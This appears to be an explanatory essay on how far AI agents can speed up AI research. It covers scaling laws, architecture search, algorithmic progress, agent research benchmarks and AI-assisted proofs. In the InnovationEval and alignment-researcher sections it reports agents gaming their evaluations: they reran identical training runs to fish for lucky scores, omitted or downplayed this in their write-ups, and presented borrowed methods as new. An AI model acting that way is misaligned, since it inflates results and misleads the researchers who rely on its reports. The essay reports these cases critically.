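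Small runs also distorted the 2020 scaling law found by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. The law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, many of them much larger than Kaplan's, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2-fold. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and was trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues list causes of the error that later work identified, including the small size of the original runs and how Kaplan's team counted parameters. Correcting the error required more experiments that included larger models.

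### Twelve thousand networks on 800 processors

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words. Klaus Greff and colleagues compared eight variants of the LSTM in 5,400 runs, using about 15 years of processor time, and found none significantly better than the standard version.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated the design itself in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For images, their method repeated four steps:

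1. A controller, which is itself a neural network, writes out a design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer.
2. A program builds that network and trains it on small photographs from a standard collection called CIFAR-10.
3. The program measures its accuracy on images held back from training.
4. The controller changes its own weights so that choices from designs that beat the recent average become more likely.

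The search ran 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors and tested 12,800 designs. After further tuning, the best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier network built on a similar scheme, a difference of nine images out of 10,000. Another hand-designed network in the same comparison had already reached an error rate of 3.46%.

In a more successful follow-up in 2018, Zoph and colleagues searched for a small block of layers on CIFAR-10, then stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet. That network beat the best human designs by 1.2 percentage points, so in this case a search on a small dataset found a design that also worked well on a larger one.

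The controllers might have learned to design good networks, or almost any design available to them might have been good. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) by drawing designs at random from the same options used by DARTS, a leading search method of the time. On a standard language test, where lower scores are better, random search scored 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS.

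Most of the value therefore seems to have come from the list of options, which people wrote. The result doesn't apply directly to the 2017 system, whose controller beat random search in Zoph and Le's own comparison. But it weakens the idea that a program learned much about design from testing thousands of networks.

### Searches with more freedom

Google's next searches started from the transformer. For the Evolved Transformer (2019), David So and colleagues repeatedly made random changes to good designs and kept the best. The resulting design translated better than the original transformer at every size they tried, but the smallest model gained the most, 0.7 points on the usual translation score. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, retested dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase. Most of the changes, whether proposed by people or programs, did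 not meaningfully improve it.

Primer (2021), a transformer variant, came from an automated search that rearranged basic mathematical operations. David So and colleagues found that two simple changes accounted for most of its advantage. One squares the output of ReLU, a standard function inside the network, and the other adds a small convolution to the attention mechanism. In their tests, a 1.9-billion-parameter Primer matched an ordinary transformer with a third of the training compute, and the savings grew with scale. NVIDIA later used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 models.

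Xiangning Chen and colleagues searched for a new training rule instead of a new network, and found Lion (2023). Lion computes only whether each weight should move up or down, then moves every weight by the same amount. It saves memory by storing one running average per weight where Adam stores two. Lion cut pretraining compute by up to a factor of five on some image tasks, but on language models it performed about as well as Adam or slightly better.

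The team first tried random search on a task that needed little compute, but the best of two million random programs was still far worse than the standard version of Adam. Good programs were so rare that the search needed guidance. Some programs that won on small tasks failed on larger ones, so the team retested the promising ones on progressively larger tasks.

Primer and Lion are the best evidence from this period that automated search can find improvements people had missed. Both are incremental because they replace one component of an existing system and leave the field's questions and explanations unchanged. People also kept finding such components without automated search. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes the training rule Muon as beginning to displace the standard version of Adam. Keller Jordan and others had developed Muon in 2024 during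 a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so small experiments helped in that case too.

### How researchers found the transformer

Attention came from a problem with translating long sentences. Translation networks in 2014 compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio designed a network that could look back at any word of the source while it wrote each word of the translation. Their network was still recurrent, so it had to process words in order, which left processors that can do thousands of calculations at once partly idle.

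In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google showed that a small network without recurrence could use attention to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, a member of that team, then worked with seven others on a translation model that dropped recurrence. They published it as the transformer in June 2017.

The transformer team trained its largest model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, or 28 processor-days, while Zoph and Le's automated search for image-model designs had used about 22,400. The comparison understates the transformer's relative computing use, because it covers only the final run and the processors were newer. The paper lists about 20 variants of the model, but its contribution note credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", and nobody has published the total. The team used this extensive trial and error to develop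 an idea it already had.

In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. This was odd because the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged. In response, the team developed the residual network, which adds shortcuts so that each group of layers has to learn only a correction to its input, and went on to train versions with 152 layers. Transformers use the same shortcuts. The team ran its small-image experiments on two processors, though the record doesn't show how many attempts failed.

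Zoph and Le let their controller choose shortcut connections because people had already shown that these worked. For language, the controller could choose only the internal wiring of a recurrent network, so it could not have produced a transformer no matter how many designs it tested. Zoph and Le presented that work in April 2017, two months before the transformer appeared.

Most hand-made designs have been forgotten, so these two successes are not a fair sample. Scaling laws are a partial exception to the pattern, since Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both needed many training runs to find them.

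### A few large ideas or many small ones

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power yield a more capable model. Researchers measure it by the compute it saves. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach a result and a new method needs only *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. An earlier study estimated that the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from.

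In one study, researchers removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gave a 21.7-fold gain when multiplied together, but the combined system was only 7.9 times as efficient. The improvements overlap, so a laboratory that multiplies the gains from its separate experiments will overestimate its progress.

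The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold, which breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
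| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else tested | 2.6-fold | 12% |

By this account, two ideas accounted for 88% of the progress, and a long list of refinements accounted for the rest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs. They add that some methods could even look harmful at small scale and help only at large scale, in which case researchers without enough compute would not discover them.

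The study extrapolates a long way, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that an earlier version used LSTM runs of under 10<sup>17</sup> operations to infer gains at up to 10<sup>23</sup>. The two large ideas kept a majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% either way, but the exact multipliers are uncertain. The study also stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data.

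Better data may be the largest source of compute savings. Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, with budgets of up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Better text reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han don't dismiss work on models, because much of it kept large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text, as they have less capacity to waste on bad text.

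This finding supports the throughput claim more than Gundlach's finding does. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that many of the improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by testing one dataset against another. Such work could speed up a great deal without producing a new paradigm.

Estimates of the overall pace vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a common scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The guess in Epoch AI's essay is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates with halving times of six to eight months and argues that two concern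 the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean a steady supply of new ideas, because an old idea can save more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues show this with the mixture-of-experts transformer, whose advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as budgets rise, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

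Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this distorts companies' own figures only slightly, because they probably compare models made a short time apart. In his hypothetical example, a company's new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3 at the new training budget and 2.5 at the previous year's.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can train a model with relatively little compute and yet need enormous amounts for the experiments needed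 to learn how.

Much of the recent progress has come after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

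Progress in pretraining has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's measure of prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The acceleration coincides with the spread of coding agents, but larger training runs, better data or a single good idea could also explain it.

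Up to 2023, progress in network design appears to have come mostly from a few large ideas. Data improved through many incremental steps, and small automated experiments seem most likely to speed up this kind of data work.

### Architecture searches run by language models

Language models can now propose designs themselves, so a search need not be limited to a fixed set of options. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) gave such a system notes from 100 papers and asked it to improve DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative to the transformer. The computation DeltaNet needs for attention grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. In each round, a language model reads relevant notes and past results, writes the code for a new design, trains it and records the lessons.

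Over 1,773 rounds, the system tried its designs on models of about 20 million parameters and retested the promising ones at 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five of those at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The best averaged 52.01 points across 16 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human design. The weakest of the five scored 51.11, barely above DeltaNet. The small tests therefore helped predict results at 1.3 billion parameters, but that is still far below the size of a frontier model.

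All five designs adjust how much the network relies on nearby and distant text, using a kind of gate that people had already invented. Xu and colleagues classed 10.1% of all the designs as novel because they traced them to neither the notes nor the system's earlier results. Only about seven of the 105 winners (6.6%) were novel. Novel designs therefore succeeded about 4% of the time, compared with about 7% for those based on the system's own experience. A search that rewards success on the next test will therefore learn to produce fewer novel designs.

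*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers from July 2025, appears to describe the same search under the name ASI-Arch, since the number of rounds and the five named designs are identical. It reports that the search used 20,000 processor-hours and that the running total of winning designs rose steadily with computing time, which the researchers called a scaling law for scientific discovery. The winners were all refinements within one family of networks, so the law describes incremental results and gives no reason to expect breakthroughs at a similar rate.

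Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It sped up a calculation used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened their training by 1%. The project avoided the problem of scale because engineers could time the new code on the real hardware instead of using a small model to stand in for a large one.

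In its largest experiment, ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning a collection of web and academic text, and Xu and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text. The average score across 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17 to 44.13. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 27.49 to 46.13, though scores on several tests of everyday reasoning fell slightly. The best human-made collection in the comparison averaged 42.42, which was 1.71 points below ASI-Evolve's.

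## Whether AI agents can invent new methods

ASI-Evolve started from a human design and kept the changes that raised a score. To invent a method, an agent also has to come up with its own idea, turn it into working code and judge honestly whether it helped. Several groups tested agents on this in 2026.

### A training method the agents had never seen

For InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to come up with a technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did. SDPO was too recent for either model to have learned about it in training.

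SDPO is a form of post-training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and each attempt gets one score. If the model writes a program that crashes, the score gives no hint about which line was wrong. With SDPO, the model acts as its own teacher:

1. The model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message.
2. With the feedback in view, it works out again how likely it would be to write each word of that answer.
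3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

Words that led to the mistake become less likely, so the model learns from each word instead of from one score for the whole attempt. This is a useful refinement of an existing training method, which probably makes it an incremental result by the definition used here. InnovationEval therefore requires much less than inventing a new paradigm.

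Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Sol improved on that method slightly, apparently by copying other existing methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the old method could have trained for more steps in the same time. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, which reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

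Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. The best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even though the method hasn't changed. The transcripts show that both models recognised this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented borrowed or ineffective methods as new in their write-ups. A laboratory running a thousand such agents would have to check every report by hand.

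Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would invent the method. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO too, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published result, so the agents had trouble making a good idea work, not only coming up with one.

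The test covers only one invention, which is a known success. Nobody has counted the human teams that used as much computing time on post-training and found nothing. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on such work than models from a year earlier would have.

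### More attempts at 140 smaller problems

In May, *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 140 narrower problems. In each, an agent must improve one part of a machine-learning system, such as a layer of a network or the rule that adjusts its weights. The agent receives the code for at least three strong human methods. It can change only that part and can't raise its score by making the model larger than a set limit.

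For a measure with no natural maximum, let *g* be the agent's improvement over the worst human method, divided by the best human method's improvement over the worst. The score is then

100 × (3<sup>*g*</sup> − 1) / (3<sup>*g*</sup> + 1).

A method scores 0 if it matches the worst human method, 50 if it matches the best, and 80 if it doubles the best method's lead. Measures such as accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, use a different formula with the same anchors. Lyu and colleagues test every method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and take the geometric mean of its scores, which penalises methods that work in only one setting. A method that scores 80, 50 and 10 gets 34, where an ordinary average would give 47.

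| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest human methods | – | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The human methods average less than 50 because different methods win in different settings. Opus 4.6 beat them in two of the twelve research areas, robotics and optimisation, and Gemini beat them in three. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown. New components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help.

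An agent in the main comparison could run only three tests, while people had developed the competing methods over years. Lyu and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of giving agents more attempts, one of the few direct tests of throughput in AI research. They had Gemini produce many independent proposals for some of the quicker tasks, and in another trial gave it many more rounds of experiments. Both raised the best score on easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, neither brought Gemini up to the level of the best human method.

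They then tried an evolutionary search, which mutates and selects programs, and a method that retrains the AI model on the results of its experiments. Scores held steady or rose in the two settings where the systems could see their scores, but fell in the third, where they could not. The systems had learned from the extra experiments to do well in the visible settings.

In a further trial, Lyu and colleagues let agents decide how to use their research compute. The standard rules for five language-model tasks allowed three training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In this trial, agents could replace the first two with runs of smaller models, down to 51 million parameters. A run's compute is its number of parameters times the amount of text, so two full runs use about as much as 13 of the smallest ones on the same text. Four of the five agents did worse when given this choice. The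 exception, GPT-5.4, used little of its compute budget, while Opus 4.6 used a lot and still did worse. Lyu and colleagues blame poor judgement about which experiments to run, though misleading results from the small models could have contributed.

These scores are for the models of spring 2026. Lyu and colleagues tested ten more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, on a subset of 30 tasks, but gave each only one test run. All of these models are older than those in InnovationEval. A newer benchmark suggests that the difficulty remains. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported in November that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges, even though they had 12 hours, powerful processors and the freedom to design their own experiments and measures.

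### Two questions from unpublished papers

Benchmarks need a score, but much of research consists of deciding what to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to judge the results. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike what it was given before.

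The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and a separate budget for processors. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They criticized poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and unclear writing.

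Both reviewers found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were disappointing. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent more than 100 hours defending the claim that no such detector could work. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

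Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more throughput would not have fixed this. Automated reviewers raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different idea.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in case the model or the software around it was to blame. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It found a better dataset than Opus did, but still contributed nothing new.

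Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading work written by an AI. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred those. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. They recruited colleagues with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or couldn't abandon an early conclusion.

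One AI-written paper passed blind review at a workshop in 2025, and another, which people helped to prepare, passed at a major language-research conference. But a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and reviewers at these conferences are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers.

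### Choosing between research proposals

If agents can generate good ideas but abandon them too soon, better judgement about which ideas deserve more work would help a lot. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured one part of this judgement, known as research taste. They asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals for experiments, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. In August the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time.

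The human figure depends on which ratings and pairs are counted. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, their agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% for ratings they still felt strongly about after the discussion, and to 77% once the benchmark kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Experts can tell a very good proposal from a weak one, but they often disagree when proposals are closer in quality.

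The difference between 60% and 77% matters more than it may seem. Suppose a judge's ratings have correlation ρ with the experts' ratings and both follow a normal distribution. The judge will then agree with the experts on a random pair with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

By this formula, 60% agreement corresponds to ρ = 0.31 and 77% to ρ = 0.75. A judge at 0.31 who picked the proposal they rated highest out of a million would do no better, on average, than a judge at 0.75 who did the same with 28. Both correlations are probably too high, because the pairs in TASTE are easier than random ones. The correlations also measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed. Still, the calculation gives an idea of how many extra proposals would make up for poor taste.

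Newer models have not done better so far. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reports that two other recent models scored near chance in a November rerun. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so the rankings of individual models are unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and no web searches. The researchers and the model might each judge better with more time.

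These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, cited by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, in which AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. The tasks differ because there is a long record of benchmark scores to learn from, while a proposal in AI safety may concern a risk that nobody has yet found a way to measure.

### Where automated researchers beat people

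Agents do much better when the measures are good. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and giving in to tricks that get around safety training. Each fault already had several public benchmarks.

Five agents based on Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the score with the other agents. The score was based on how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

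share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The final score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. For all ten faults, the top method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

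For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 methods. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of trying many methods against a good measure than of who has better ideas. It does support the throughput claim for incremental results.

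As the agents made more attempts, their scores kept rising across the ten faults, but the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or fell slightly. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed the same approach from an earlier paper, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues made two agents propose only methods that another model rated as novel, the scores stayed about the same or improved. In open-ended tests of the trained models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

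Some of the agents cheated, much as those in InnovationEval had. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods came from cheating.

Success on small models doesn't always carry over to models that companies sell. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. They far outperformed people on the chosen measure, but the benefit vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Chen and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of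 the stronger Opus 4.8 and raised the Opus model's alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%.

### Proofs that no experiment could supply

Mathematicians can make discoveries without running experiments, so their field helps to separate better reasoning from faster testing. The Riemann hypothesis, which researchers proved with AI in November 2026, shows the difference. It dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. These zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon had used computers to check the first ten trillion zeros, and all of them fitted the hypothesis. Checking another ten trillion would have made people more confident, but no number of checks could prove a statement about infinitely many zeros.

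In October 2026, AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Over several decades, researchers reduced this to about 1.31<sup>*n*</sup>, but the hypothesis was that any algorithm would need at least *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* greater than 1. The new algorithm takes 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> steps. Its exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for every such *c*, it takes fewer than *c*<sup>*n*</sup> steps once *n* is large enough.

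OpenAI released its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October with a computer-checked proof, and people posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, which was also refuted, so theorists now have to ask again which of those problems are hard. By the definition used here, the refutation is a conceptual breakthrough because it changed the field's questions.

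Another result from the same month shows why the size of an improvement is a poor guide to its importance. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One of the problems it covers, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers on a list of *n* add up to zero. Theorists had assumed that the running time must grow essentially as *n*<sup>2</sup>, and the new algorithm lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the time, even if the new algorithm adds no overhead. A program that scored algorithms by speed would give this one almost no extra credit, even though it refutes an assumption that many other results relied on.

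AI has also been used for a more conventional search. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> + *ax* + *b*. Given two solutions in fractions, a simple calculation usually produces another. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

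The new curves are an incremental result and don't settle the main question, which is whether the rank can grow without limit. A single curve can disprove a particular proposed limit, but mathematicians will need an argument about all curves to answer that question.

Computers can check both kinds of result exactly. To confirm that a curve has rank at least 32, a program only has to verify that 32 solutions satisfy the equation and are independent. Ease of checking therefore doesn't explain why one project overturned an assumption and the other extended a record. A more likely reason is that the models working on 3-SAT found a new argument, while the curve searches ran an existing technique further. The comparison is imperfect because the problems differ in difficulty and an AI model may try many arguments before one works. But a model can change its whole approach between attempts at a proof,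 while a search through a fixed family of curves keeps the same approach throughout.

Current models also reason well about research problems they have not seen. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reports on a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each about a day's work for a leading expert. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run calculations, solved 98% of them for less than $3 each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same score for the hardest level of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath. Yet Astra could not fully reproduce the gain from SDPO, a method it apparently remembered. That task required it to draw conclusions from noisy training runs, whereas the physics problems came with a precise question and a definite answer.

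### What exact checking contributes

Software such as Lean checks a proof line by line and rejects it if any step does not follow from the rules. This makes it useful to generate many attempts even when nearly all of them are wrong. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, an AI system that makes 50,000 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof. On average it will produce five, and the checker will accept only the correct ones.

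Now suppose the check is a small training run that always passes good ideas but also passes 1% of bad ones. The same 50,000 attempts yield five good ideas and about 500 bad ones, and someone has to tell them apart. Ten times as many attempts would yield 50 good ideas and about 5,000 bad ones, so still only about 1% of the ideas that pass would be good.

An exact checker also rejects a wrong proof however many times an agent submits it, whereas an agent can repeat a noisy training run until the score looks good. Researchers can build on a checked result without repeating the work, and developers can train a model by rewarding each correct proof, with little risk of rewarding a mistake.

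The checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving, and people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. In the cases above, people had supplied the questions long before. Bernhard Riemann posed his in the nineteenth century, and Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999.

A few questions in AI research can be checked almost as well, but those most relevant to a new paradigm cannot.

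| Question | Available check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does an algorithm need fewer steps? | A formal proof | It may not be faster in practice |
| Does new code run faster with the same output? | Timing and testing it on the real hardware | Tests may miss rare errors |
| Does a change help a small model? | Repeated training runs | Noise, and the result may not hold at larger scale |
| Does training fix a known fault, such as deception? | Several benchmarks, including a hidden one | Models may behave differently in real use |
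| Does a new design work in the largest models? | A full-sized training run | It may take months and cost a great deal |
| Is a research question worth pursuing? | Expert opinion | Experts often disagree |

The agents' results in 2026 roughly follow this order. AlphaEvolve's faster code and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis belong near the top of the table, and the rejected papers near the bottom. Lyu and colleagues call the remaining challenge "scalable discovery under unscalable verification".

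Proofs can still affect which AI designs researchers consider. In 2023 Alman and Zhao Song used the stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that, in some cases, the time needed to compute a transformer's attention must grow almost as fast as the square of the text's length. That argument no longer holds, so a much faster exact method may exist. If an AI system finds one, a proof checker could verify proofs of its correctness and running time. But if the method requires a different kind of network, researchers will have to train that network to find out whether it learns as well as existing transformers.

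## Forecasts of faster discovery and what they assume

Coding agents have made parts of AI research much faster, and forecasters disagree about how much sooner this will lead to new methods and paradigms. That depends on what research requires besides the work agents now do.

### What the companies have measured

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

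*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the first figure as more than three days of research output for each day of human work. But the figure counts hours, not results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total.

OpenAI links the record number of experiments per researcher to greater use of its coding agent, but notes that its compute also grew significantly, so the agent may account for only part of the increase.

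OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share would be small even if agents made many decisions, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue is better evidence of who makes the decisions. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

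Anthropic reports similar figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

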